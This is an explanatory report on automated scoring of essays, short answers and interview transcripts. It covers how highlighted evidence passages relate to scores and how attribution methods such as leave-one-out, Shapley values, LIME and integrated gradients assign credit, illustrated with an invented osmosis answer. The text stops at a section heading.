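# Highlighting the evidence for automated scores: how passages are linked to scores, tested and used by reviewers

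## Automated scores and the passages behind them

Automated scoring uses software to mark work that people would otherwise grade by hand, such as essays, exam answers, recorded job interviews, lessons and, more recently, transcripts of AI systems at work. Many systems now display one or more passages from the assessed text next to the score as evidence for it. A teacher who underlines a sentence has usually just awarded a mark for it, but with software the connection between passage and score depends on how the developers built the system. In some products, one program sets the score and another picks the passage.

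In this report, the *scorer* is the automated system that assigns the score, and the *reviewer* is the person who checks, confirms or overturns it. A *span* is a continuous stretch of the assessed text, from one word to several sentences. A *highlight* is one or more spans that a system shows to a reader as evidence for a score.

Different people want that evidence for different reasons. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes test takers, who need to trust that a score is fair, from test developers, who need to know what kinds of evidence their scorer detects reliably. Teachers, administrators and policymakers also act on the results and want grounds for relying on them. Scoring systems have been slow to meet these needs. In a 2023 competition organised by the US National Center for Education Statistics to score open-ended mathematics answers,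 several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the criteria for interpretability.

### Rubrics and criteria

A *rubric* is the written set of scoring rules, and a *criterion* is one separately scored item within it. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) point out in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* that researchers use "rubric", "trait", "dimension" and "criterion" almost interchangeably.

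Holistic scoring gives one score to the whole piece of work, while analytic scoring gives a score on each criterion. Two widely used essay collections show the difference. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with a single whole-number score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English, each with six scores from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions.

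If a criterion requires an example, a reviewer can judge whether the highlighted passage is one. But a holistic score of 4 out of 6 may depend on the organisation of the entire essay, in which case no single sentence accounts for it.

The type of task matters too. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, contrasts short-answer marking with essay scoring. A short answer runs to two or three sentences, and the scorer has to recognise correct content however the student phrases it. The essays in scoring research are typically about 300 words long, and their marks mostly reflect the quality of the writing rather than its content.

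### Kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers use hand-built features, which are measurable properties of a text chosen by developers, such as its length, syntactic complexity or variety of vocabulary. A regression then gives each property a weight and adds up the results. Williamson considers these the only scorers whose workings experts can fully interpret. Designers also control whether the features relate to the skill being tested, but they may still choose a feature like length, which is easy to count but is not the same as quality.

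A second approach starts from an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its words in context. BERT and RoBERTa are widely used examples. Developers take an encoder already trained on a large body of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on answers that people have marked. The resulting scorer maps the numbers for a new answer to a score. Nobody has written down the features it uses, so finding out whether they are relevant to the rubric requires investigation.

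The newest scorers are prompted language models. A general-purpose model is given a written instruction, the answer and some version of the rubric, and it generates a score, often without any training on marked answers to that question. Developers therefore do not have to build a new scorer for every task. In Williamson's comparison, the drawbacks are that the same answer may not receive the same score every time and that developers cannot fully specify or control the model's training data.

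### A running example

One small invented case will serve throughout. A question asks students to explain osmosis, give an example and state a consequence. The rubric gives 2 points for explaining the process, 1 for an example and 1 for a consequence, so the maximum is 4. A student writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "In osmosis, water moves through a partially permeable membrane from a dilute solution to a more concentrated one." | Explains the process |
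| S2 | "So the water crosses the membrane towards the side with more dissolved material." | Restates the process |
| S3 | "An example is water passing from the soil into the root hairs of a plant." | Gives the example |
| S4 | "This involves turgor pressure, solute potential and the plasma membrane." | Strings technical terms together without stating a consequence |

The right score is 3: 2 for the process, 1 for the example and nothing for a consequence.

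The scorer follows a different rule. It adds 2 points if S1, S2 or both are present, 1 point if S3 is present and 1 point if S4 is present, so all four sentences together score 4. The technical vocabulary in S4 is a *shortcut*, a feature that raises the automated score but earns no points under the rubric. Reviewers usually can't see a real scorer's rule. This example states the rule so that readers can compare any highlight with what the scorer actually does.

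### Measuring agreement with human scores

Developers usually judge a scorer by how well its scores match those of human markers. The standard measure for essays and short answers is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and it penalises a large difference more than a small one, because it squares the differences. It can be written as

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

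The observed figure compares the two scores that each answer received. The chance figure pairs every human score with every automated score, regardless of which answer they belong to. Textbooks weight each pair of scores i and j by (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)², where k is the number of levels on the scale, but the constant (k − 1)² cancels. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number.

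Suppose a human marker and two scorers mark four answers to the osmosis question:

| Answer | Human | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both scorers match the human on three answers out of four. Scorer A's one error is 1 point, so its squared differences add up to 1 and their mean is 0.25. Pairing each of the four human scores with each of A's four scores gives 16 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 48, so the mean expected by chance is 3. A's QWK is therefore 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92. Scorer B's one error is 2 points, so its mean squared difference is 4/4 = 1. The mean expected by chance is also 3, so B's QWK is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

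Scorer A gives the third answer a 4 instead of the correct 3, the same error as in the running example. A QWK of 0.92 doesn't help a reviewer find that answer or see that a string of technical terms caused the mistake, though a value that high would look excellent in a published evaluation.

QWK also differs from the ordinary correlation that some vendors report. A scorer that gave the four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 would mark every student a point too low. Its scores would still correlate perfectly with the human marker's, but its QWK would be about 0.71.

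Kucia and colleagues used QWK to compare prompted language models under two instructions, one that listed only the names of the criteria and the scale, and one that included the full rubric. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.53 on the holistic ASAP 2.0 scores with the short instruction and 0.60 with the full rubric. On the six ELLIPSE criteria, agreement fell from 0.32 to 0.24 with the full rubric. These open-weight models are well behind the current best and were not trained on the essays, so the levels are a poor guide to what scorers can do now. The gap between the two collections is more interesting, because the models in this experiment agreed least with people on scores by criterion, where a highlight is easiest to check.

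### Where systems show evidence today

The best-documented case from exam marking is a scorer that a team at RIKEN, a national research institute in Japan, built for short written answers about a Japanese text. Funayama's (2020) presentation on the state of this scoring and its route to practical use, *国語記述式答案自動採点の現状と実応用に向けて*, describes a system that predicts both the points for each criterion and the passage that grounds them. In one example, students explain a claim about Western culture. The rubric includes 2 points for placing the attitude in the West ("Europe" also counts), 3 for saying that other people differ from oneself and 3 for the idea of using words to the full. A sample answer receives 2, 3, 3 and 3 points on four criteria.

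To train the scorer, the team needs students' answers, the points on each criterion and the passages that people marked as the basis for those points. About 200 answers per question are enough, according to Funayama. The system can also learn to locate passages from the points alone, but less accurately. Results depend heavily on the question. The scorer does well where the rubric asks for specific information and human markers agree with each other. It does poorly on a question about a character's feelings, where the rubric accepts a wide range of expressions with a negative nuance.

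Yoyogi Seminar, a chain of exam-preparation schools, planned to use the scorer in a training course for high-school students from July 2021, according to Tohoku University's *Text Assessment System Provides Automatic Scoring Functionality for Online Learning* (2021). That announcement covers only the scoring, not the evidence passages. In the poster *Natural Language Understanding Team*, the team's leader, Inui (2023), dates the commercial launch to 2021 and lists the display of evidence for each criterion as a feature, describing it as a way to make scores explainable and convincing. He also proposes using the scorer to double-check human marking.

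That last role is close to what regulators in England will accept. Under Ofqual's rules, AI alone cannot determine a student's mark in a regulated qualification, though Williamson sees promise in using AI for quality assurance. Either way, a person remains in the process and may look at highlights, among other things.

The same arrangement suits classroom observation. An observer rates a lesson against a teaching rubric, an automated scorer can do so from a transcript, and the highlighted passage would be a teacher's question or an exchange with a pupil. But a transcript is much longer than an exam answer, so a reviewer who goes straight to one highlighted exchange skips nearly all of the lesson, including anything that might count against the score.

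In hiring, vendors' technical documents are more informative than their product pages. According to the *2025 Explainability Statement* from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software to employers, its scorer uses a transcript of the candidate's answers and does not use video or tone of voice. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa turns each answer into 768 numbers, and a regression turns those into a score for one of 19 competencies, such as adaptability or communication. The rubric for each competency has five levels, from novice to expert. About 60 trained raters supplied the human scores, and two or three of them rated each answer. The company reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the automated scores and the raters' scores.

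To explain its models, HireVue deletes individual sentences and phrases and records how the score changes. Its staff then look for patterns in the passages with large effects. For example, "handle change very easily" was important in the adaptability model. HireVue makes a stronger claim about the same kind of analysis in a guide for corporate buyers, saying that it identifies the sentences and phrases that "drove the score".

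Recruiters may instead see explanations from Interview Insights, which Hirevue (2025) also offers. This product runs Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on the transcript to find behaviours that the rubric lists in advance, and uses them to write detailed explanations of the competency ratings. The score itself comes from RoBERTa and a regression, so a behaviour that Claude finds may be in the transcript and relevant to the rubric without having influenced the score. Hirevue (2026) sells these explanations as part of an add-on, according to its product terms of October 2026. The add-on also includes "annotated transcripts", but there the phrase refers to time stamps, speaker labels, and the tags and flags that users add themselves.

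Other vendors make similar promises with less detail. VidCruiter advertises on its product page, *AI Candidate Screening*, that every result comes with a written rationale pointing to specific content in the candidate's transcript. The page does not establish that the cited content determined the score.

Knockri, another hiring-software company, has tried to patent a design that ties scores more closely to passages. Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Behavioral Classification* contains the US examiner's decision, which reproduces the company's claims. In the design, one model labels each sentence of the transcript with behaviours from a fixed list, and a second model finds the exact words that express the behaviour. The system weights the behaviours by importance, computes scores from them, and displays the transcript on a dashboard with the relevant words marked. The examiner rejected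 the claims as an abstract idea, and most of them also as obvious in light of earlier applications. The application describes what Knockri wants to protect, which may not be what it sells.

In Knockri's design, the behaviours that the system detects feed into the score, unlike an explanation from a separate model. However, the marking on each word reflects the estimated probability that the word belongs to a class of behaviour, not the number of points it added to the score.

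## What a highlight can mean

Knockri's word markings reflect a probability, HireVue's deletion analysis measures a change in the score, and the behaviours that Claude finds for recruiters may have had no effect on the score at all. On a screen, any of these could appear as the same coloured passage. A reader can take such a passage to mean four different things:

- It moved the score: the scorer would have given a different score without it.
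- It warrants the score: under the rubric, it earns the points in question.
- It occurs in the assessed text as quoted.
- It is a good place to start checking: a reviewer who begins there is more likely to notice an error in the score.

In the osmosis example, the technical terms in S4 raise the score from 3, the correct score, to 4. The table shows five highlights a system might display for that answer.

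| Highlight | Moved the score? | Warrants the point? | In the text as quoted? | Good place to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, for the process | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| S2, for the consequence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| S3, for the example | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| S3 reworded as "Water enters a plant's roots from the soil" | Yes, as S3 | Yes, as S3 | No | No |
| S4, for the consequence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

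S1 earns its 2 points, but the score stays at 4 without it because S2 alone is enough for the scorer. S2 begins with "So" and looks more like a consequence than anything else in the answer. A reviewer who reads it closely will see that it only restates the process, and may then realise that the student never gave a consequence. Highlighting S2 is therefore useful, even though S2 neither changed the score nor earns the consequence point. S1 and S3 lead to points that the student deserves, so a reviewer who stops there will confirm the wrong total.

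Marks on paper scripts are ambiguous too. In *Examiners' annotations*, Crisp and Johnson (2006) had six mathematics and six business studies examiners mark scripts from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England usually take at 16, and interviewed them about their underlinings and comments. The examiners said they annotated to justify their decisions to others and to support their own thinking. One called annotation "my way of thinking aloud but without talking aloud". One business studies examiner made about one annotation per script, while the other five made 15 to 18. Crisp and Johnson found no obvious relationship between annotation and reliability.

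The exam board Cambridge International warns schools in *Where can I find more information on how particular annotations are used* that the number of annotations may not correspond to the mark. Its page *What do the annotations on copies of scripts mean* adds that examiners may leave out annotations when the mark alone is enough for a supervisor. So even when the same person scores and annotates a script, a passage without annotations may have earned points.

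### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two terms from research on explaining language models describe part of what a highlight can mean. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A highlight is plausible to the extent that it matches what people would accept as the reason for the score, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the scorer's output depended on.

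A highlight is therefore faithful if the passage affected the score. Plausibility is close to warrant but weaker, because a warranted passage has to earn a point under the rubric, while a plausible one only has to convince the reader. S4 contains real biological terms, so a hurried reviewer might well accept it as a reason for full marks.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparing highlights with passages that people have marked. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation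 and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its output.

They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misrepresent what the model did for some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find such a case. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Researchers still have no agreed way to answer these questions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

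Research on citations makes the same distinction. Some AI systems retrieve documents, answer a question and cite a document for each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which also influenced it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write the answer first and then attach a document that supports it. That citation is correct, but it looks the same as one the model relied on. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

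Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and a control. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then asked the question again. One model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The untuned version of the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Training the model further to find correct answers did not reduce these rates. These 7-billion-parameter models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages may not apply to a modern scorer. But the experiment shows that a few matching words can be enough to change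 which passage a model cites, and an essay usually repeats the words of its question many times.

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it also supports the statement. For a score highlight, influence and support have to stay separate, because a reviewer most needs to see S4, which moved the score but doesn't support it.

### Four principles for explaining a score

Kim and colleagues ask for more than a faithful highlight. They derive four principles for an interpretable scorer from the needs of test takers, developers and the people who use test results.

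| Principle | What it requires | Need behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation reflects the computation that produced the score | Every group depends on it, whether to trust, repair or use the scores |
| Groundedness | The scorer starts from features that people can understand and find in the student's work and the task | Teachers, administrators and policymakers need to check that the features match the rubric |
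| Traceability | The scorer works in separate steps, each with clear inputs and a defined role in the reasoning | Developers need to find the part that requires repair, and learners benefit from step-by-step feedback |
| Interchangeability | A person can carry out any step and replace the scorer's result | Test takers need someone to be able to correct an error |

The table simplifies Kim and colleagues' account by assigning each principle to one group. They derive traceability and interchangeability together, from a general need to inspect the scoring process and intervene in it.

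By these standards, a highlight gives a reviewer rather little. Kim and colleagues consider that maps colouring a text by each part's contribution are not grounded, traceable or interchangeable in their sense. They also reject as unfaithful the explanations that a language model writes on request. In the osmosis example, a highlight on S4 can be fully faithful without showing the reviewer that the scorer counted S4 as a consequence. If the display listed "consequence: present, 1 point", the reviewer could change "present" to "absent" and the total would fall to 3. Kim and colleagues have built a scorer that permits this kind of correction, with some loss of accuracy. They also warn that an interpretable scorer can create a false sense of validity if nobody audits it.

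### The argument for highlighting

The usual case for showing highlights to reviewers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The highlight shows what moved the score.
2. A reviewer can judge whether that passage earns the score.
3. So a reviewer who sees the highlight can catch wrong scores.

With S4 highlighted, the argument works as intended. The reviewer reads S4, finds no consequence in it and lowers the score to 3.

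Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To test premise 1, researchers have to change the text, because people's opinions of the highlight can't test it. For example, they could delete the highlighted passage, score the answer again, and compare the change in score with the change from deleting other passages. Premise 2 is about people, so researchers could give reviewers the passage and the rubric, hide the automated score, and compare their judgements with those of an expert panel that read the whole answer. The conclusion requires an experiment in which reviewers check a mixture of right and wrong scores, some with highlights and some without. Researchers would have to count the correct scores that reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch, since a highlight that made reviewers suspicious of every score would also increase the number of errors caught.

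Evidence for both premises would not establish the conclusion without a further assumption, that the highlight includes the place where the scoring went wrong. Suppose the system highlights only S3, which moved the score by 1 point, and the reviewer correctly judges that S3 earns that point. The reviewer would still miss the error if it is in S4, which nobody has checked.

Whether readers can assume this depends on the kind of highlight. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish highlights that summarise a text from highlights that give evidence for a decision. A summary should contain everything needed to reach the decision. Evidence only has to support a decision that the model made on the full text, and may leave out other passages that mattered. S1, S3 and S4 together could serve as a summary of the osmosis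 answer, because the scorer still gives them 4 points. S3 alone is evidence for one of the points. A student who complains that the scorer "ignored" an unmarked sentence has read the highlight as a summary. This mistake is more likely when a product doesn't state which kind of highlight it shows.

Fok and Weld (2023) criticize Premise 1 more radically. In *In Search of Verifiability*, they argue that an explanation helps someone decide a particular case only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is "largely irrelevant". In their example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through and draws a path. Anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, and it makes no difference how the AI found it. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

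Scoring has the same asymmetry. A highlighted sentence that gives a valid example confirms the example point, but if it doesn't, the student may still have given one elsewhere. Fok and Weld seem right about the single answer, since the highlight on S2 can expose the error even if it isn't faithful. However, they limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging a model. Debugging requires premise 1, and it can help more students than a reviewer's correction of one 4 to a 3, because a developer who learns that technical vocabulary affected the score can look for the same shortcut in every other answer.

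### Passages that lower the score or count only together

The argument applies only when there is a passage to mark and that passage raised the score. Suppose the student had added "Osmosis requires energy from the cell", which is false, and the scorer subtracted a point for it. Deleting that sentence would raise the score. A display that uses one colour for every influential passage would make the error look like a merit, so it needs a second colour or a sign to mark passages that lowered the score.

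Other passages have no fixed value of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that colouring a text by importance assumes that each part contributes independently of the others. They do not endorse this assumption, and ordinary rubrics break it. One question in ASAP-SAS, a public collection of short answers by US school students, asks for a character trait and supporting evidence from the story. Kim and colleagues note that it has a two-part scoring scheme, but a detail from the story is evidence only in relation to the trait the student named. Some criteria are all or nothing. In *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics, the model that checks each answer may mark a criterion as present only if the answer meets every part of it.

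If a criterion gives 2 points for a trait and its evidence together, and nothing for either alone, deleting either one lowers the score by 2 points. The separate effects then add up to 4 on a criterion worth 2. The osmosis answer has the opposite problem, because deleting S1 or S2 alone doesn't change the score, but deleting both lowers it by 2 points. In either case, readers need to see the two passages marked as a pair to know what the criterion score depended on.

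### Qualities of the whole text

Organisation is harder still, because it depends on how the passages relate to each other. If the student had written the four osmosis sentences in reverse order, a human marker might well think the answer worse organised. The invented scorer would still give it 4, because the sentences themselves would be unchanged. To test whether a real scorer responds to organisation, a researcher would have to shuffle the sentences, since deleting them also changes the content.

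This difficulty is inherent in holistic rubrics. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) presents a prompt for scoring students' narratives on a four-point holistic rubric. The language model has to identify evidence in the response, choose the score whose description "as a whole" best fits that evidence, and give a rationale connecting the two. It should give a longer narrative a higher score only if the extra text supplies more of what the rubric describes.

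Unlike a written rationale, a highlighted sentence cannot describe how paragraphs relate to each other. Highlighting words such as "first" and "however" would mark common signs of organisation, but a badly organised essay can contain plenty of them. For organisation, a highlight is probably most useful as a place to start checking, such as a point where the argument jumps.

### Missing content

If the scorer had correctly given the osmosis answer 3 points, the student might ask why it didn't earn the fourth. No sentence in the answer explains the loss, because the student never stated a consequence. An answer can also earn credit for leaving something out. The instructions in *RuACT* give the example of a criterion that an answer must not mention strawberries, which "Apples are red" meets. A scorer may also give a 0 because it found nothing to justify a higher score, a pattern that Jacovi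 and Goldberg call the default class.

One workaround is to mark the place where the missing content should have been. *STEPS* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, uses another model to locate errors in mathematical solutions. When a step is missing, that model is instructed to select the segment just before the gap. This works for a derivation, where each step has a fixed place. In the osmosis answer, the missing consequence could have followed S2, S3 or S4, so there is no single place to mark.

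Another solution is to mark omissions in a model answer. For *Marking* (Sonkar, Mallick and colleagues, 2024), biology experts coloured the correct, incorrect and irrelevant parts of students' answers, and then coloured the parts of a model answer that each student had left out. They marked 318 answers to 11 college-level questions. The researchers trained language models on a general collection of sentence pairs and tested them on the biology answers. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.42 at telling correct, incorrect and irrelevant words apart. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that it finds, and 1 is perfect. The models labelled only the students' words. *Marking* defines the task of finding omissions and provides expert markings for it, but doesn't report how well any model does it.

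Sahu and Bhowmick (2025), in *Directed Graph-alignment Approach for Identification of Gaps in Short Answers*, did measure this. One of their questions is how to test minerals for hardness without tools. The model answer is to rub them together and see which one scratches the other. One student wrote only that you could rub them together, so the expert marked "seeing which one scratches the other" in the model answer as the gap. The system turns both answers into networks of phrases joined by relations, matches the two networks as well as it can, and reports unmatched parts of the model answer as gaps.

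On 926 answers to 82 questions, the best F1 scores for the three collections were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.39, and the 0.39 came from the researchers' own earlier system. The scores are low partly because a gap has no definite edges. For a question about muscles, one expert marked "is to move bones" and another "move bones". Second experts agreed with 71 to 84% of the gaps the first experts had marked. A current language model might do much better than this matching method, which needs no training on marked gaps, but the uncertainty about what to mark would remain.

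When the highlight is on the model answer, the coloured words are no longer the student's, so the reviewer has to read the student's whole answer to confirm that nothing equivalent appears in it. The method suits a question with one correct answer better than the osmosis question, for which any valid consequence is correct. If the model answer mentions plant cells becoming firm, a student might think that only this consequence would have counted.

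*Automatic Feedback Generation for Short Answer Questions using Answer Diagnostic Graphs* (2025) describes a reading-comprehension system that generates feedback on how a student's understanding departs from the structure of the source passage. The system uses the student's response, the points for each criterion and the *justification cues*, which are the spans the points are based on.

All of this depends on detecting the omission, and language models have been poor at that. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they had difficulty identifying text removed from a document, and that inserting placeholders at the gaps helped considerably. A scorer cannot insert placeholders, because it would have to know where the gaps are.

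Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in models that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often each checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Across eight designs, the checkers succeeded in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking votes didn't solve the problem. The researchers attribute it to asking a general question about omissions, which doesn't direct the model to any particular fact or passage to examine.

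Listing the facts established in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped to detect omissions. One version of this procedure detected 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

An exam rubric already lists the criteria, so a display could have one line for each and state "consequence: none found" instead of colouring a passage. A reviewer can check that against a four-sentence response in a few seconds, but checking it for an hour-long lesson or interview means reading the entire transcript.

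## Measuring how much each passage moved the score

Most automated scorers output a score without recording which sentences influenced it. Developers who want to highlight those sentences have to calculate an *attribution* for each span afterwards, a number that estimates how much the span contributed to the score. The methods below all work on a finished scorer without changing it. They vary the text in different ways, so they can give the same sentence different attributions.

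In the formulas, N is the set of all n sentences in an answer, and f(T) is the score when only the sentences in T remain. For the osmosis answer, n is 4 and f(N) is also 4. An empty answer scores 0.

### Leaving out one sentence at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out deletion. Developers score the full answer, delete one sentence, score the rest and take the difference:

LOO(i) = f(N) − f(N without i)

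Deleting only S1 or only S2 leaves the osmosis answer's score at 4, because either one can replace the other. Deleting S3 or S4 lowers the score to 3. The values for S1 to S4 are therefore 0, 0, 1 and 1.

This takes n + 1 calls to the scorer, which is 5 for the osmosis answer and 31 for an essay of 30 sentences, and requires no access to the scorer's internal workings. HireVue's deletion analysis of interview answers works on the same principle, and so does a tool that *iScore* (2024) describes for summaries scored by language models. In the tool's usage scenario, a learning engineer is surprised that removing the first sentence of a summary sharply lowers its score.

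Leave-one-out deletion is reliable only if the scorer treats a shortened answer like any other answer. A deletion can leave a pronoun without its noun, or a "So" with nothing before it, and the score may change because of that damage rather than the missing content. Scores from prompted language models can also vary from run to run, so developers have to score each version several times, or they may mistake this variation for the effect of deleting a sentence.

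### Sharing out the whole score

The four leave-one-out values add up to only 2, although the answer scored 4. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, always add up to the full difference between the answer's score and that of an empty answer. The calculation starts with an empty answer, adds the sentences one by one in some order, and records how much each one raises the score. It then averages each sentence's contribution over all possible orders.

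In the osmosis answer, S1 to S4 can be added in 24 orders. S1 adds 2 points in the half where it comes before S2 and nothing in the other half, because S2 has already added those points. S1 therefore averages 1 point, and so does S2 by the same reasoning. S3 and S4 each add 1 point in every order, so all four Shapley values are 1.

The general formula groups the orders by which sentences came earlier:

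φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(T with i) − f(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that does not contain sentence i, and |T| is the number of sentences in T. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in T come before i.

An exact calculation requires scoring all 2ⁿ subsets of an answer's n sentences. That takes 16 calls for the osmosis answer but more than a billion for an answer with 30 sentences. In practice, developers estimate the values from a sample of random sentence orders. With ten orders, the estimate for S1 would have a standard error of about 0.32, which is large relative to a value of 1.

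SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known set of tools for estimating Shapley values for a model's inputs. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used it to give each sentence of a lesson transcript one value. Using sentences rather than words reduces the number of input subsets.

Shapley values rely on odd inputs even more than leave-one-out deletion does. One of the 16 subsets contains only S4, and another is empty. A real scorer was probably never trained on student answers like these, yet its scores for them count towards the average.

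### Why the two methods disagree about S1

Leave-one-out deletion measures how much the score for this particular text would have changed if the student had not written S1. The score would still have been 4, so 0 is correct. Shapley values divide the 4 points among the four sentences, giving equal shares to sentences that play the same role. S1 and S2 play the same role and jointly earn 2 points, so 1 each is also correct.

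Neither list of numbers shows that S1 and S2 are substitutes. A scorer that gave 1 point per sentence would have the same Shapley values. So would a scorer that gave 2 points only when S1 and S2 were both present, even though removing S1 would lower its score by 2 points.

To tell these cases apart, developers have to delete pairs:

I(i, j) = f(N) − f(N without i) − f(N without j) + f(N without both)

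For S1 and S2, this is 4 − 4 − 4 + 2 = −2. A negative result means the sentences can replace each other. If the scorer required both, the result would be 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = +2, and if each earned 1 point independently, it would be 0. The osmosis answer has 6 pairs and a 30-sentence essay has 435. Testing that many is practical with a fast scorer but takes a lot of compute with a large language model.

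### Fitting a simpler model

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated scorer near one input with a simple formula. Developers create random versions of the answer with some parts missing, score each version, and fit a linear model:

f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted weight wᵢ is the attribution for that part. The fit gives more importance to versions that resemble the original, which is why LIME's explanations are called local. The scoring model runs once for each version, and the developers choose how many versions to score.

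The simple formula assumes that contributions add up, and S1 and S2 break that assumption. If the developers score all 16 versions of the osmosis answer and give them equal weight, the best-fitting formula is 0.5 plus 1 for each sentence present. It predicts 4.5 for the full answer, 3.5 without S1 and 2.5 without S1 and S2, but the actual scores are 4, 4 and 2.

The result also depends on what counts as "near". If each sentence has probability p of staying in, the best weight for S1 is 2(1 − p), and the weight for S3 is always 1. Keeping sentences half the time gives S1 a weight of 1, the same as its Shapley value. Keeping them 90% of the time gives 0.2, and the weight approaches the leave-one-out value of 0 as p approaches 1. A developer could therefore remove S1 from the highlight by changing this one sampling setting, without changing the scorer.

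### Following the gradient

Neural scorers allow a different approach. They turn words into numbers, so developers can calculate the gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as each number changes slightly. A gradient at the full text can miss a sentence whose contribution has levelled off. Integrated gradients therefore average the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline, b, to the actual text, x:

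IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the student's text. The attributions add up to the difference between the scores for these two inputs. The model represents each word as many numbers, so developers add up the attributions for those numbers to get one attribution for the word.

The invented osmosis scorer treats each sentence as either present or absent, so it has no gradient unless we define partial presence. Let a and b now be the degrees, from 0 to 1, to which S1 and S2 are present, and suppose they contribute 2(a + b − ab) points. The gradient for S1 is then 2(1 − b). At the full answer, where b = 1, this is 0, the same as leave-one-out. Averaged over the path, it is 1, the same as the Shapley value.

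But the rule 2(a² + b − a²b) would also give every possible answer the right score. Under that rule, integrated gradients give S1 about 0.67 and S2 about 1.33. The difference comes entirely from how the rule scores partly present sentences, which never occur in an exam. Real neural scorers have the same problem, because a point halfway between a word and the baseline is usually not a word.

*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) applied integrated gradients to two neural essay scorers, with an empty essay as the baseline. One scorer, SkipFlow, gave almost no credit to anything after the first 30% of the example essay in the paper. The other spread its attributions over the full text, but gave more to words such as "is", "was" and "a" than to words related to the topic. Both scorers had agreed well with human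 markers (QWK of 0.76 and 0.78). These scorers are old, so the experiment is more useful as an example of what attributions can reveal than as evidence about current scorers.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Cost for n sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | n + 1 calls |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2ⁿ calls |
| Linear fit, sentences kept 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One call per sampled version |
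| Linear fit, sentences kept 90% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | One call per sampled version |
| Integrated gradients, with 2(a + b − ab) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One gradient calculation per step on the path |

All five rows give S4 its full point, so any of them could help a reviewer find the scoring error. But none of them distinguishes S4 from S3, which deserved its point.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

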